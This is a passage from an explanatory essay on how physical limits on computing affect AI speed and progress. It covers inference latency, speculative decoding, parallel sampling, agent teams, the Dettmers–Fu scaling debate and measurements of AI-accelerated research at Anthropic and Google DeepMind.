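New chips have improved this kind of speed slowly. Under the fuller model, the highest speed for Llama 3 70B is 105 tokens per second on NVIDIA's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100, even though peak 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about eightfold over those three generations.

### Measurements on one to eight GPUs

*Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (Mirzaei and Mitra, 2026) measured how different ways of dividing a model among GPUs affect its speed. Mirzaei and Mitra ran models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on up to eight A100 GPUs, using prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 200. They compared splitting every layer among the GPUs, giving each GPU its own group of layers, and mixtures of the two.

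Splitting every layer among all eight GPUs gave the shortest time per token, even though communication between the GPUs took up 30% to 40% of that time. Giving each GPU its own group of layers required much less communication, but each token had to pass through the groups in order, so with few users most of the GPUs sat idle. This second method did better at reading the prompt, because a long prompt supplies enough work to keep all the GPUs busy.

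While the models generated text, the links carried at most about 150 gigabytes per second, a quarter of their rated bandwidth, because each message was small and most of the time went to starting and coordinating exchanges. This supports the claim in *Inference economics of language models* that delay limits fast text generation more than bandwidth does.

The time per token was still falling at eight GPUs, so the experiment did not reach the point where adding GPUs slows a model down. This is consistent with the simple formula, which puts the shortest time per token at about 40 GPUs for the 32-billion-parameter model, with its two exchanges per layer in this software. Mirzaei and Mitra's formula would put it at fewer GPUs for the same hop delay, because every GPU in their setup takes part in every exchange.

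### Keeping the parameters on the chip

The fastest services of 2026 avoid much of the reading time by using a different kind of memory. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory among its processing cores. This memory is far faster than the separate memory chips beside a GPU. According to SemiAnalysis, machines with this kind of memory can serve a single user at speeds that chips with GPU-style memory cannot reach.

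| Model | Chip maker | Reported tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | up to 750 | 1.3 ms |
| Kimi K2.6, a trillion parameters | Cerebras | 981 | 1.0 ms |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cerebras | 2,100–2,500 | 0.4–0.5 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq | up to 3,431 | 0.3 ms |

The GPT-5.6 figure comes from a Cerebras announcement, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026). VentureBeat reported the speed of Kimi K2.6 in May. The last two rows come from *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026), and the Llama speed is Cerebras's own claim.

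At four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs the memory of at least 12 wafers. Cerebras puts a group of consecutive layers on each wafer, and each token passes through the wafers in sequence. Adding wafers makes room for a larger model or more users, but it does not shorten the path of a single token.

Generating tokens faster does not speed up a whole task by the same factor. Cerebras says GPT-5.6 Sol produces output on its chips 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, based on speeds reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But in Cerebras's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol finished the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, only seven times as fast, in 11 hours compared with 78. The models may have written different amounts of text, so the gap may not come from the chips alone. A cleaner comparison used the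 same model on both kinds of hardware. On GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks, the fast version took 5.6 times less time from start to finish, with no loss of quality.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding reduces the number of steps the large model must run in sequence. A small, fast model drafts several tokens one at a time, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass. It can do this because the whole draft is already available.

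The check compares the probability p that the large model gives a token with the probability q that the small model gave it. If p is at least as high as q, the software keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability the small model had set too low. The resulting text has exactly the same statistics as text from the large model alone.

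If each token has a probability α of passing and the draft has γ tokens, the average number of tokens gained per round is

(1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α).

Typical values of α are 0.7 to 0.9. With α at 0.8, a five-token draft yields an average of 3.4 tokens and a ten-token draft yields 4.5, but the average can't exceed five however long the draft is. A token is accepted only if every earlier one was, so the tenth is accepted just 11% of the time.

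The small model also has to draft its tokens one at a time. Suppose that in the worked case it takes 1 millisecond per token, about the minimum the simple formula gives for Llama 3 8B. Drafting five tokens and checking them once then takes 8.6 milliseconds and yields 3.4 tokens on average, which reduces the time per token from 3.6 milliseconds to 2.6. The gain is larger if the main model is slower. For a model with 405 billion parameters, *Inference economics of language models* estimates that speculative decoding would raise the most economical speed from 35 tokens per second to 71 at a similar cost per token.

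### Nerve signals and light

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, so a signal takes 0.8 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. Light travels 2.5 million times faster and covers that distance in a third of a nanosecond. Many of the brain's long fibres are thinner and slower, and at 10 metres per second the same trip takes 10 milliseconds. Signals in a chip's wires travel at between a third and a thirtieth of the speed of light, which is at least 80,000 times as fast as in the fastest nerve fibres.

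In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared neurons with processors to argue that machines could think far faster than people. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a processor's clock ticks about two billion times per second, ten million times as fast. Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

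Clock speed greatly overstates the speed advantage of present models over neurons. In the worked case, a token takes 3.6 milliseconds, or about 6.6 million ticks of an H100's clock, while a neuron at its top rate fires every 5 milliseconds. The model completes 200 dependent matrix multiplications per token, or about 55,000 per second, around 280 times the neuron's rate. A matrix multiplication and a nerve pulse are not equivalent steps, but this ratio is tens of thousands of times smaller than the ratio Bostrom took from clock speeds.

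Comparing output speeds gives a similar figure. At four characters per token, 750 tokens per second is 3,000 characters, or about a page of text, every second. A person speaking 150 words per minute produces about 15 characters per second, so the model produces text about 200 times as fast. Nobody knows how many tokens of a model's reasoning match a second of human thought, so this does not show that the model thinks 200 times as fast.

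### Why a very large mind cannot also be very fast

Bostrom also argued that fast signals would let a machine be much larger than a brain. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across. An electronic one could be more than 1,000 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet.

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future of technology, examined such machines in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999). One design is a sphere of diamond-like material 18,000 kilometres across. Light takes 60 milliseconds to cross it, and in that time a processor running at an H100's clock speed would complete 110 million cycles. Sandberg argued that distant parts of such a mind could not communicate quickly and would have to do most of their thinking separately.

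A rough calculation shows how size limits speed. Suppose a machine must keep the same ratio as a brain between the time its parts take to act and the time signals take to cross it. Light is 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals, so a machine as wide as a brain, about 15 centimetres, could run up to 2.5 million times faster than a brain. A machine filling a 100-metre hall could run less than 4,000 times faster, and Sandberg's sphere would have to run about 50 times slower. Using the brain's slower fibres for comparison would raise all these limits about tenfold, but larger machines would still have to run slower than smaller ones.

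Parts of a large machine can still run at full speed if they seldom need to exchange data. Bostrom made a similar point about separate minds. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a message sent halfway round the world at the speed of light would seem to take more than 18 hours, about as long as a jet flight over the same distance seems to a passenger. He therefore expected fast minds that work together closely to live in the same building.

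### Independent attempts and longer reasoning

A company with enough chips can run many copies of a model as easily as one. Ten groups of 45 GPUs can each generate a separate text at 277 tokens per second. Bostrom called a mind made of many smaller ones a collective intelligence, and expected it to excel at problems that divide into parts whose solutions can be checked separately.

The simplest use of extra copies is to let each attempt the whole problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and a checker can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

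1 − (1 − s)^k.

If each attempt independently has a probability s = 10% of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of 44 succeeds 99% of the time. Without a way to check answers, people often take the most common one, which helps only if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong answer.

In practice the gain is smaller, because some problems are much harder than others. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 167 programming problems. A single attempt solved 62% of them on average. Using the official tests to pick the best of eight independent attempts raised the share to 78%. If the model had a 62% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, eight attempts would have solved practically all of them. Instead,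 it solved some problems almost every time and others hardly ever.

The study mainly compared copies working independently with copies working in turn, each revising the previous answer. The researchers tested several models on the programming problems and on 30 competition mathematics problems, with no limit on how long a model could reason before each answer. For the same number of answers, independent attempts did better overall.

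Gu and colleagues then tested three explanations for the gap. The independent attempts ended with a vote or a selection, but adding the same step to the revised answers did not close the gap. Revision also makes the input longer, but adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant program code before a question did not lower accuracy. The best explanation was that a model shown an earlier answer explored less. It reasoned more briefly and produced very similar solutions, and one model repeated a wrong answer to a mathematics problem almost word for word. Because the later attempts were shorter, the two methods used different amounts of computation, so the result does not show which is better for a fixed number of tokens.

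In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) held the number of tokens fixed and got the opposite result. They tested five open models on three sets of mathematics and science questions, with three, six or nine attempts of at most 4,096 tokens each. Attempts that built on earlier ones did better than independent attempts in 43 of the 45 comparisons. The largest gap came from a model with 235 billion parameters, which answered 76.7% of one set correctly by revising six times but only 30% by voting among six independent attempts. Each mathematics set had only 30 questions, so a single question changed a score by 3.3 percentage points, but the gap of 46.7 points amounts to 14 questions.

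The limit on length probably explains much of the disagreement. A hard competition problem can take far more than 4,096 tokens of reasoning. If six copies all reach the limit before finishing, a vote among them cannot supply the missing steps, but a second attempt can continue from where the first stopped. In the Google DeepMind experiments, each attempt could already run as long as it needed, and a fresh start helped more than another revision. Together the studies suggest that a model first needs a chain of reasoning long enough for the problem, and that independent copies help most after that.

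At 277 tokens per second, six full attempts take 89 seconds if run one after another, and 15 seconds if six copies run them in parallel.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, planning and physical simulation, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. They use Sudoku as an example. A solver can fill many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so the solver must work through a long chain of steps. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding solvers greatly speeds up only the easy ones.

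The formal definition amounts to calling a problem parallel if it is in NC and inherently serial if it is not. The claim that some efficiently solvable problems are inherently serial is therefore the same as the conjecture that P and NC differ. This conjecture is unproved, and Liu and colleagues state it as an assumption.

One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, eight rules set each cell's new value, one rule for each combination of its own value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can simulate any computer, so if the conjecture is true, no efficient parallel method can always skip ahead to the row's state many steps later. The same holds for predicting the motion of many colliding balls, because Fredkin and Toffoli's design shows that colliding balls can carry out any computation.

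The argument applies to language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it performs a fixed number of dependent steps, however wide the layers are. A single pass therefore cannot solve inherently serial problems of every size. A model can solve them if it writes out enough intermediate steps, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass and extends the chain. Liu and colleagues also prove that a common type of diffusion model, which produces its output by removing noise in many rounds, cannot solve these problems however many rounds it uses.

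The hypothesis is less informative about any particular task, because the theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem as it grows, and most cases that arise in practice may have shortcuts. An approximate answer may also be good enough and much easier to compute in parallel. Extra copies can shorten some chains of steps by guessing. For example, several Sudoku solvers could each try a different digit in the same square and continue from there, but nearly all of that work would be wasted, and each further guess multiplies the number of solvers needed. Liu and colleagues accept that the amount of computation matters more than its order for problems where even the best known serial method takes exponentially many steps.

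### Controlled tests of agent teams

Copies can also divide a task and communicate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as web search. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- agents that worked independently, with a program joining their outputs at the end
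- agents that reported to a coordinator
- agents that discussed the task with one another
- agents that did both

The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. Every combination used the same instructions and tools. The researchers also matched the total number of reasoning rounds, so a team's members each had fewer rounds than an agent working alone. The table gives the change in average score compared with a single agent:

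| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among several agents. One agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news, and a coordinator combines their findings. Coordinated teams scored 63% on these tasks, compared with 35% for a single agent.

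The Minecraft tasks are short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third had anything useful to do. The messages between them used rounds that a single agent could have spent on the task.

Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. The statistical model behind this finding explained only 37% of the variation in scores, but it picked the best kind of team for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. The tests of bug fixing and command-line work used 20 tasks each, so small differences in their results are uncertain.

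Because the budget was fixed, the experiment tested whether dividing a given amount of reasoning among agents helps. The effect of adding agents that each have a full budget remains untested. The experiment also measured scores instead of finishing times, so a team that scored slightly lower might still have finished sooner.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, let the total number of tokens grow. They gave teams of 1 to 32 agents eight web-programming tasks, such as building an online shop. The number of tokens per agent fell up to about eight agents and then rose, while the total rose throughout. They attribute the rise to coordination. The number of possible pairs grows from 28 with eight agents to 496 with 32.

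The figure of eight is based on tokens per agent, which measures neither quality nor time, so it does not identify the team size that finishes soonest. Tokens per agent can also fall simply because more agents share the same fixed work. Wu and colleagues separately tested a more structured team, in which a coordinator assigns specialised roles and passes on most messages. It matched other systems on quality and tokens but took longer to finish, because waiting for a coordinator adds to the chain of steps that must happen in order.

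### Faster copies and more copies

The delay formula, the sampling experiments and the tests of teams agree on one point. Extra copies readily raise the amount of work done, but they do little to shorten a chain of steps that depend on one another. Suppose a project takes a million tokens of reasoning, of which 100,000 form a single chain and the rest divide perfectly. The table gives the time it would take at the speed of the worked case and at the speed reported for GPT-5.6 Sol:

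| Copies | At 277 tokens per second | At 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 10 | 11 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 100 | 6.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| No limit | 6.0 minutes | 2.2 minutes |

As Amdahl's law predicts, going from 10 copies to 100 saves much less time than going from 1 to 10. Faster hardware shortens the time in every row by the same factor, because it speeds up the chain of sequential steps as well as the work that copies can share. The table leaves out messages between copies, which would slow large teams. It also leaves out the time agents spend waiting for programs, experiments or people, which generating tokens faster would not reduce.

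## Arguments that physical limits will or will not slow machine intelligence

Researchers who accept the same measurements of chips and clusters draw different conclusions about the future of AI. Some expect physical limits to stop most progress within a few years. Others think the limits are too distant to matter, or that better methods will work around them.

### Dettmers's case

In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, who develops ways to run AI models on cheaper hardware, published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Dettmers's definition also includes physical work, but most of the essay is about computing.

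Dettmers begins with the point that useful computing requires bringing distant data to where the arithmetic happens. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but the data still has to travel. A processor's large caches are slower than its small ones, even though both use the same technology, because the data in them is farther away. Dettmers thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip with a peak rate of 10^19 FLOP/s, but that no memory could deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. He also considers the transformer close to the best possible way of organising this movement of data, and concludes that new model designs can bring only small gains.

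Dettmers then argues that GPU performance per unit of cost stopped improving around 2018. Later gains came from features that manufacturers could add only once, such as circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and arithmetic at 16, 8 and then 4 bits. Better racks could bring further gains, but only until 2026 or 2027.

According to Dettmers, steady progress in almost any field takes exponentially growing resources. While GPUs were improving exponentially, developers could get those resources at a roughly steady cost. Without better GPUs, the cost has to grow exponentially, and Dettmers expected that growth to become physically infeasible after one or two more years. In this view, a superintelligence would face the same problem. It could fill gaps in what AI can do but could not improve itself without limit or do much to speed up the manufacture of new memory chips.

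Dettmers made a similar argument in a 2015 essay, which compared the brain with deep learning and concluded that runaway machine intelligence was nowhere near. In later online comments, tim_dettmers wrote that the brain has a far higher density of computing power than any classical computer could ever reach, and that silicon built that densely would overheat. That comparison depends on how many operations the brain performs, which nobody knows. A data centre can also take up more space than a brain and use more than the brain's 20 watts.

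### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied the same month. According to Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers vastly underuse their chips, and that designing software and hardware together could make them ten times as productive. Another summary, Plushcap's *Research POV*, puts utilization at about 20% for much state-of-the-art training. Fu also argued that current models lag behind the hardware, because developers trained them on older and smaller clusters than those already built. In January 2026 the two debated their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

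Other measurements support Fu on utilization, which averaged about 25% across NVIDIA's sample of H100 jobs and reached 55% in one well-tuned ByteDance run. Raising utilization from 20% to 55% would nearly triple the useful arithmetic, but even perfect utilization would give only a fivefold gain. Developers can make that gain only once, and it is about as much as the largest training runs grow every year.

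Clusters in late 2025 could also have supported larger training runs than any then known. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, as the equivalent of 470,000 H100s in December 2025. At 30% of peak 16-bit speed, that much hardware could have repeated Grok 4's training run, the largest then known, in about six weeks. In three months it could have done about 10^27 FLOPs, roughly the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra.

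### How the premises fared in 2026

Dettmers's essay is right that moving data gets harder as machines grow, but it overstates how fast. It describes the difficulty as growing with the square of distance. That is true of the delay along a plain wire, but repeaters make that delay proportional to distance. The time and energy spent moving data also depend on how often a chip reuses it. In the large matrix multiplications that Liu and colleagues measured, moving data outside the cores took less than a fifth of the energy.

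The claim about GPUs holds up better at some levels of numerical precision than at others. At 16-bit precision, NVIDIA's Rubin does only about 20% more operations per joule at its peak than the H100, announced four years earlier. At 8-bit precision, it does about 2.6 times as many. Much of the progress has therefore come from lower precision, as Dettmers wrote. However, the estimated efficiency limit for conventional chips is still more than 100 times Rubin's efficiency.

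Peak arithmetic speed leaves out much of the improvement, however. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the world's capacity to run AI agents with the arithmetic speed of its chips. Capacity grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic speed supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. These figures don't include prices, so they don't show whether performance per unit of cost has stalled.

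Epoch AI's findings on the supply of computing power bear more directly on the prediction that scaling would soon end. In October 2026, Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the growth in 2023 as roughly sixfold. They mention some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips. Total capacity, which includes chips sold in earlier years, has grown faster, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also covers spending:

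| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used in the largest training runs, since 2020 | about 5× |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× |
| Total AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3× |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |

If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold per year, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate. The largest training runs can then keep growing fivefold per year only if each uses a larger share of the world's chips or lasts longer. For now, they can still use a larger share. The 100,000 or so GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra were equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s, while Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in Google's TPU chips in one quarter of 2026. But that share cannot double every year for long, so the growth of training runs will probably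 slow well before it stops.

Current construction does not suggest that growth in data centre capacity will halt in 2027. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 campuses, all due for delivery that year. Most are more than half finished. They forecast total additions of 43 gigawatts in 2027, though at least one investor doubts that figure.

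Money may run short before computing reaches physical limits. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can borrow, but their borrowing can't grow exponentially forever. This fits Dettmers's claim about rising costs better than the claim that scaling is about to become physically infeasible.

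AI models also kept improving. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. This was above both the previous record of 169 and the existing trend. Dettmers's rule predicts a steady rise in the index when computation grows exponentially, but it does not predict how useful each further point will be. This progress also covers only the first year of the forecast, so the second year, 2027, remains untested.

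### The argument from distant limits

The opposite argument is that today's machines are so far from the ultimate physical limits that those limits give no reason to expect progress to slow. Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter is far beyond the combined computing power of all the world's computers. Signals travel much faster in chips than in nerves, and human intelligence can run on about 20 watts, as it does in the brain.

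The weakness of arguments based on the quantum limits is that a machine has to satisfy every limit at once, and the quantum limits are among the loosest. Heat removal, chip costs and signal delays also constrain a data centre. Even unlimited money could not get a training run past the latency wall, for example, or allow reasoning steps that depend on earlier ones to run in parallel.

The size and cost of radiators would limit computing in space long before any quantum limit did. 龙, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, reports a forecast by Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, that AI computing could reach a terawatt by 2040 and that more than half of new capacity would then go into space. Sunlight would supply the power, but a machine in space can lose heat only by radiating it. Radiating half a terawatt at 300 kelvin takes about 1,100 square kilometres of surface, roughly the area of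 Hong Kong. Physics doesn't forbid such a structure, and hotter radiators could be smaller.

Engineers can also shorten delays, add power plants or change the training method, so a practical limit that constrains progress one year may not the next.

### Can AI research accelerate itself?

An AI that does research could help build a better AI, which would then do even better research. This process, called recursive self-improvement, would be slower than if research required only thinking and programming, because researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests need chips and take time.

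O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that physical limits on computing will stall the acceleration of research. With AI's help, a team can write programs and fix faults in hours instead of days, but it still needs cluster time, power and clean data to find out whether an idea works. If each test is a two-week training run and each idea depends on the result of the last, ten ideas take at least 20 weeks, no matter how many researchers there are. More chips can shorten each run, but with the diminishing returns described earlier.

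AI systems that do research also run on chips. Epoch AI found that the cost of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use, at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Chips are already scarce, according to Sevilla in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, because demand for generated text appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company that uses more chips for AI labour may have fewer left for experiments.

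However, good researchers need fewer and smaller experiments, and Dettmers's own work is an example. He studied how leading models fixed software bugs and found that small models often failed because they copied names incorrectly or left commands unclosed. Correcting these errors raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench, a test of bug fixing, from 0% to 24%, when GPT-4o scored about 25%. His team later developed competitive coding agents with just 32 GPUs, partly because it stopped running tests to check every training example. Careful analysis replaced some computation here, but the team was catching up with larger laboratories, and improving on the best existing models may require larger experiments.

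### How far can labour replace compute?

A formula can make the disagreement more precise. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With compute held constant, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Each further doubling of labour helps by the same 46%, so there is no maximum. A more pessimistic assumption is that experiments take up 45% of the time and labour cannot shorten them at all. Amdahl's law then applies, with experiments as the serial part. The table compares the two, with the 45% serial share chosen only for illustration:

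| Increase in labour | Speed-up by Greenblatt's formula | Speed-up by Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4× | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10× | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100× | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| No limit | no limit | 2.2 |

The two give similar results for small increases in labour but different results for the very large increases that recursive self-improvement would involve, so measurements of a modest speed-up can hardly show which is right.

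Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers work four times as fast would speed up overall AI progress about 1.75 times. This is lower than the 2.1 in the table, which covers only software, because AI also improves through growth in computing power, which faster researchers don't directly speed up. If software accounts for two thirds of all progress, a 2.1-fold speed-up in software comes to about 1.75 overall.

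Estimates of the increase in labour vary widely. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result.

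### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

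The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities or because its models are less tuned to the tests.

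METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. This is evidence against O'Shei's view, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

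Tadepalli disputes METR's 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that compute also speeds up progress. By Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experimental compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for only 55% of the acceleration. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. If Tadepalli is right, limiting the compute available for research would slow the acceleration considerably.

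O'Shei mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a twelvefold gain in productivity. With fixed compute, that gain would make software progress 3.9 times faster under Greenblatt's formula and about 2 times faster under Amdahl's law with a 45% serial share. METR's estimate is closer to the second figure, but people often misjudge their own productivity, so the comparison is weak evidence that experiments are holding research back.

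*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models, not observations of current ones. Cotra also notes that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation requires AI labour to keep replacing experiments far beyond the measured range.

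### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

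In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was more positive, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The remark came without measurements, and he may have meant a later period or used the term more loosely. Both statements could also be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, as Dettmers argues, progress might have slowed without AI's help, and AI could be making up the difference.

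### Needing fewer operations

Physics limits how many operations a machine can perform per second, but it does not determine how many operations a task needs. A better algorithm can reduce that number enough to speed up the task more than any improvement in hardware would.

The logic problem 3-SAT is an extreme example. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but the number of steps still grew as 2^(cn) for some constant c. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of steps must grow at least exponentially with n for any method.

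In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c. OpenAI's proof came with a computer-checked version. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

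A made-up exponent shows how much such a change can matter. With 1,024 variables, 2^n is about 10^308. A kilogram of ordinary matter running at Lloyd's limit of 10^40 operations per second would take about 10^268 seconds to perform that many steps. If the exponent were n/log₂ n instead, the same machine would need about 10^31 steps and finish in about a nanosecond. The actual algorithm has a different exponent and may have large constant factors, so the refutation does not by itself make 3-SAT programs faster at practical sizes. But any argument that physics puts a task out of reach depends on evidence that no better algorithm exists.

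Better algorithms have also reduced the computation that AI needs. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the level. Patel puts the fall at about 60-fold per year and the improvement in performance per watt at about 40-fold. Patel attributes most of the total gain over the past three years to better models, but estimates that the best-optimised systems improved about 30-fold between NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and the next generation, Blackwell, mainly because of hardware. Costs also depend on competition and profit margins, so these figures only roughly measure how many operations developers have saved.

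Dettmers answers that ideas within one field are closely related, so each refinement adds less than the last. That may be true of current methods. But nobody has calculated the minimum number of operations an intelligent system needs, so physical limits on operations per second cannot be converted into a limit on intelligence.
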